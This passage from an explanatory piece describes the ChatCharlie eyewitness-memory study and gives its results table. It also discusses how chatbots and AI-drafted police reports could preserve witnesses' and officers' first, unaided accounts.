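A chatbot can also question a witness without suggesting anything. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), 90 people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third answered brief questions from a person, a third typed answers to the ChatCharlie chatbot, and the rest gave no early account. A week later, a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth, and the researchers checked their answers against a list of 111 details.

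| Early account | Correct details | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 85.2% |

People who had given an early account to either interviewer remembered far more and were slightly more accurate. ChatCharlie asked fixed questions and stored the replies, so it had little chance to confirm a mistake. The benefit probably came from recalling the event early, and a paper form might have worked as well. Dando and Adam also counted invented details, but their text and table are inconsistent about which group invented the most, so the study can't show whether early questioning reduces invention.

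A chatbot could be most useful when there are too many witnesses for the police to interview quickly. It would also record the first account word for word, before the witness had spoken to others or rehearsed the story. The record would include hedges such as "I think", which were more common in incorrect statements in the Stockholm studies. A sound recording would also preserve long pauses. If a witness hesitated at first but was certain by the trial, the jury could see the change, unlike the jury that heard Jennifer Thompson testify.

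Milne and May suggest that software could also prompt human interviewers to ask open questions. A 1992 study of over 600 police interviews with suspects in England and Wales found that officers routinely tried to confirm what they already assumed. But Milne and May warn that nobody yet knows how such tools affect children, traumatised people or witnesses with cognitive disabilities, or whether errors build up when several AI tools handle the same account. In June 2026 the British government opened a national centre to speed up the use of AI by all 43 police forces in England and Wales.

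Police reports could follow the same order. An officer would first dictate what he remembered, and the program would save this unchanged before showing him anything. It could then draft a report from the footage and mark where the draft differed from his account. The officer would check the footage at those points, and a court could see what he had remembered unaided. This would take him a few minutes for every report, using up some of the time departments hope to save.
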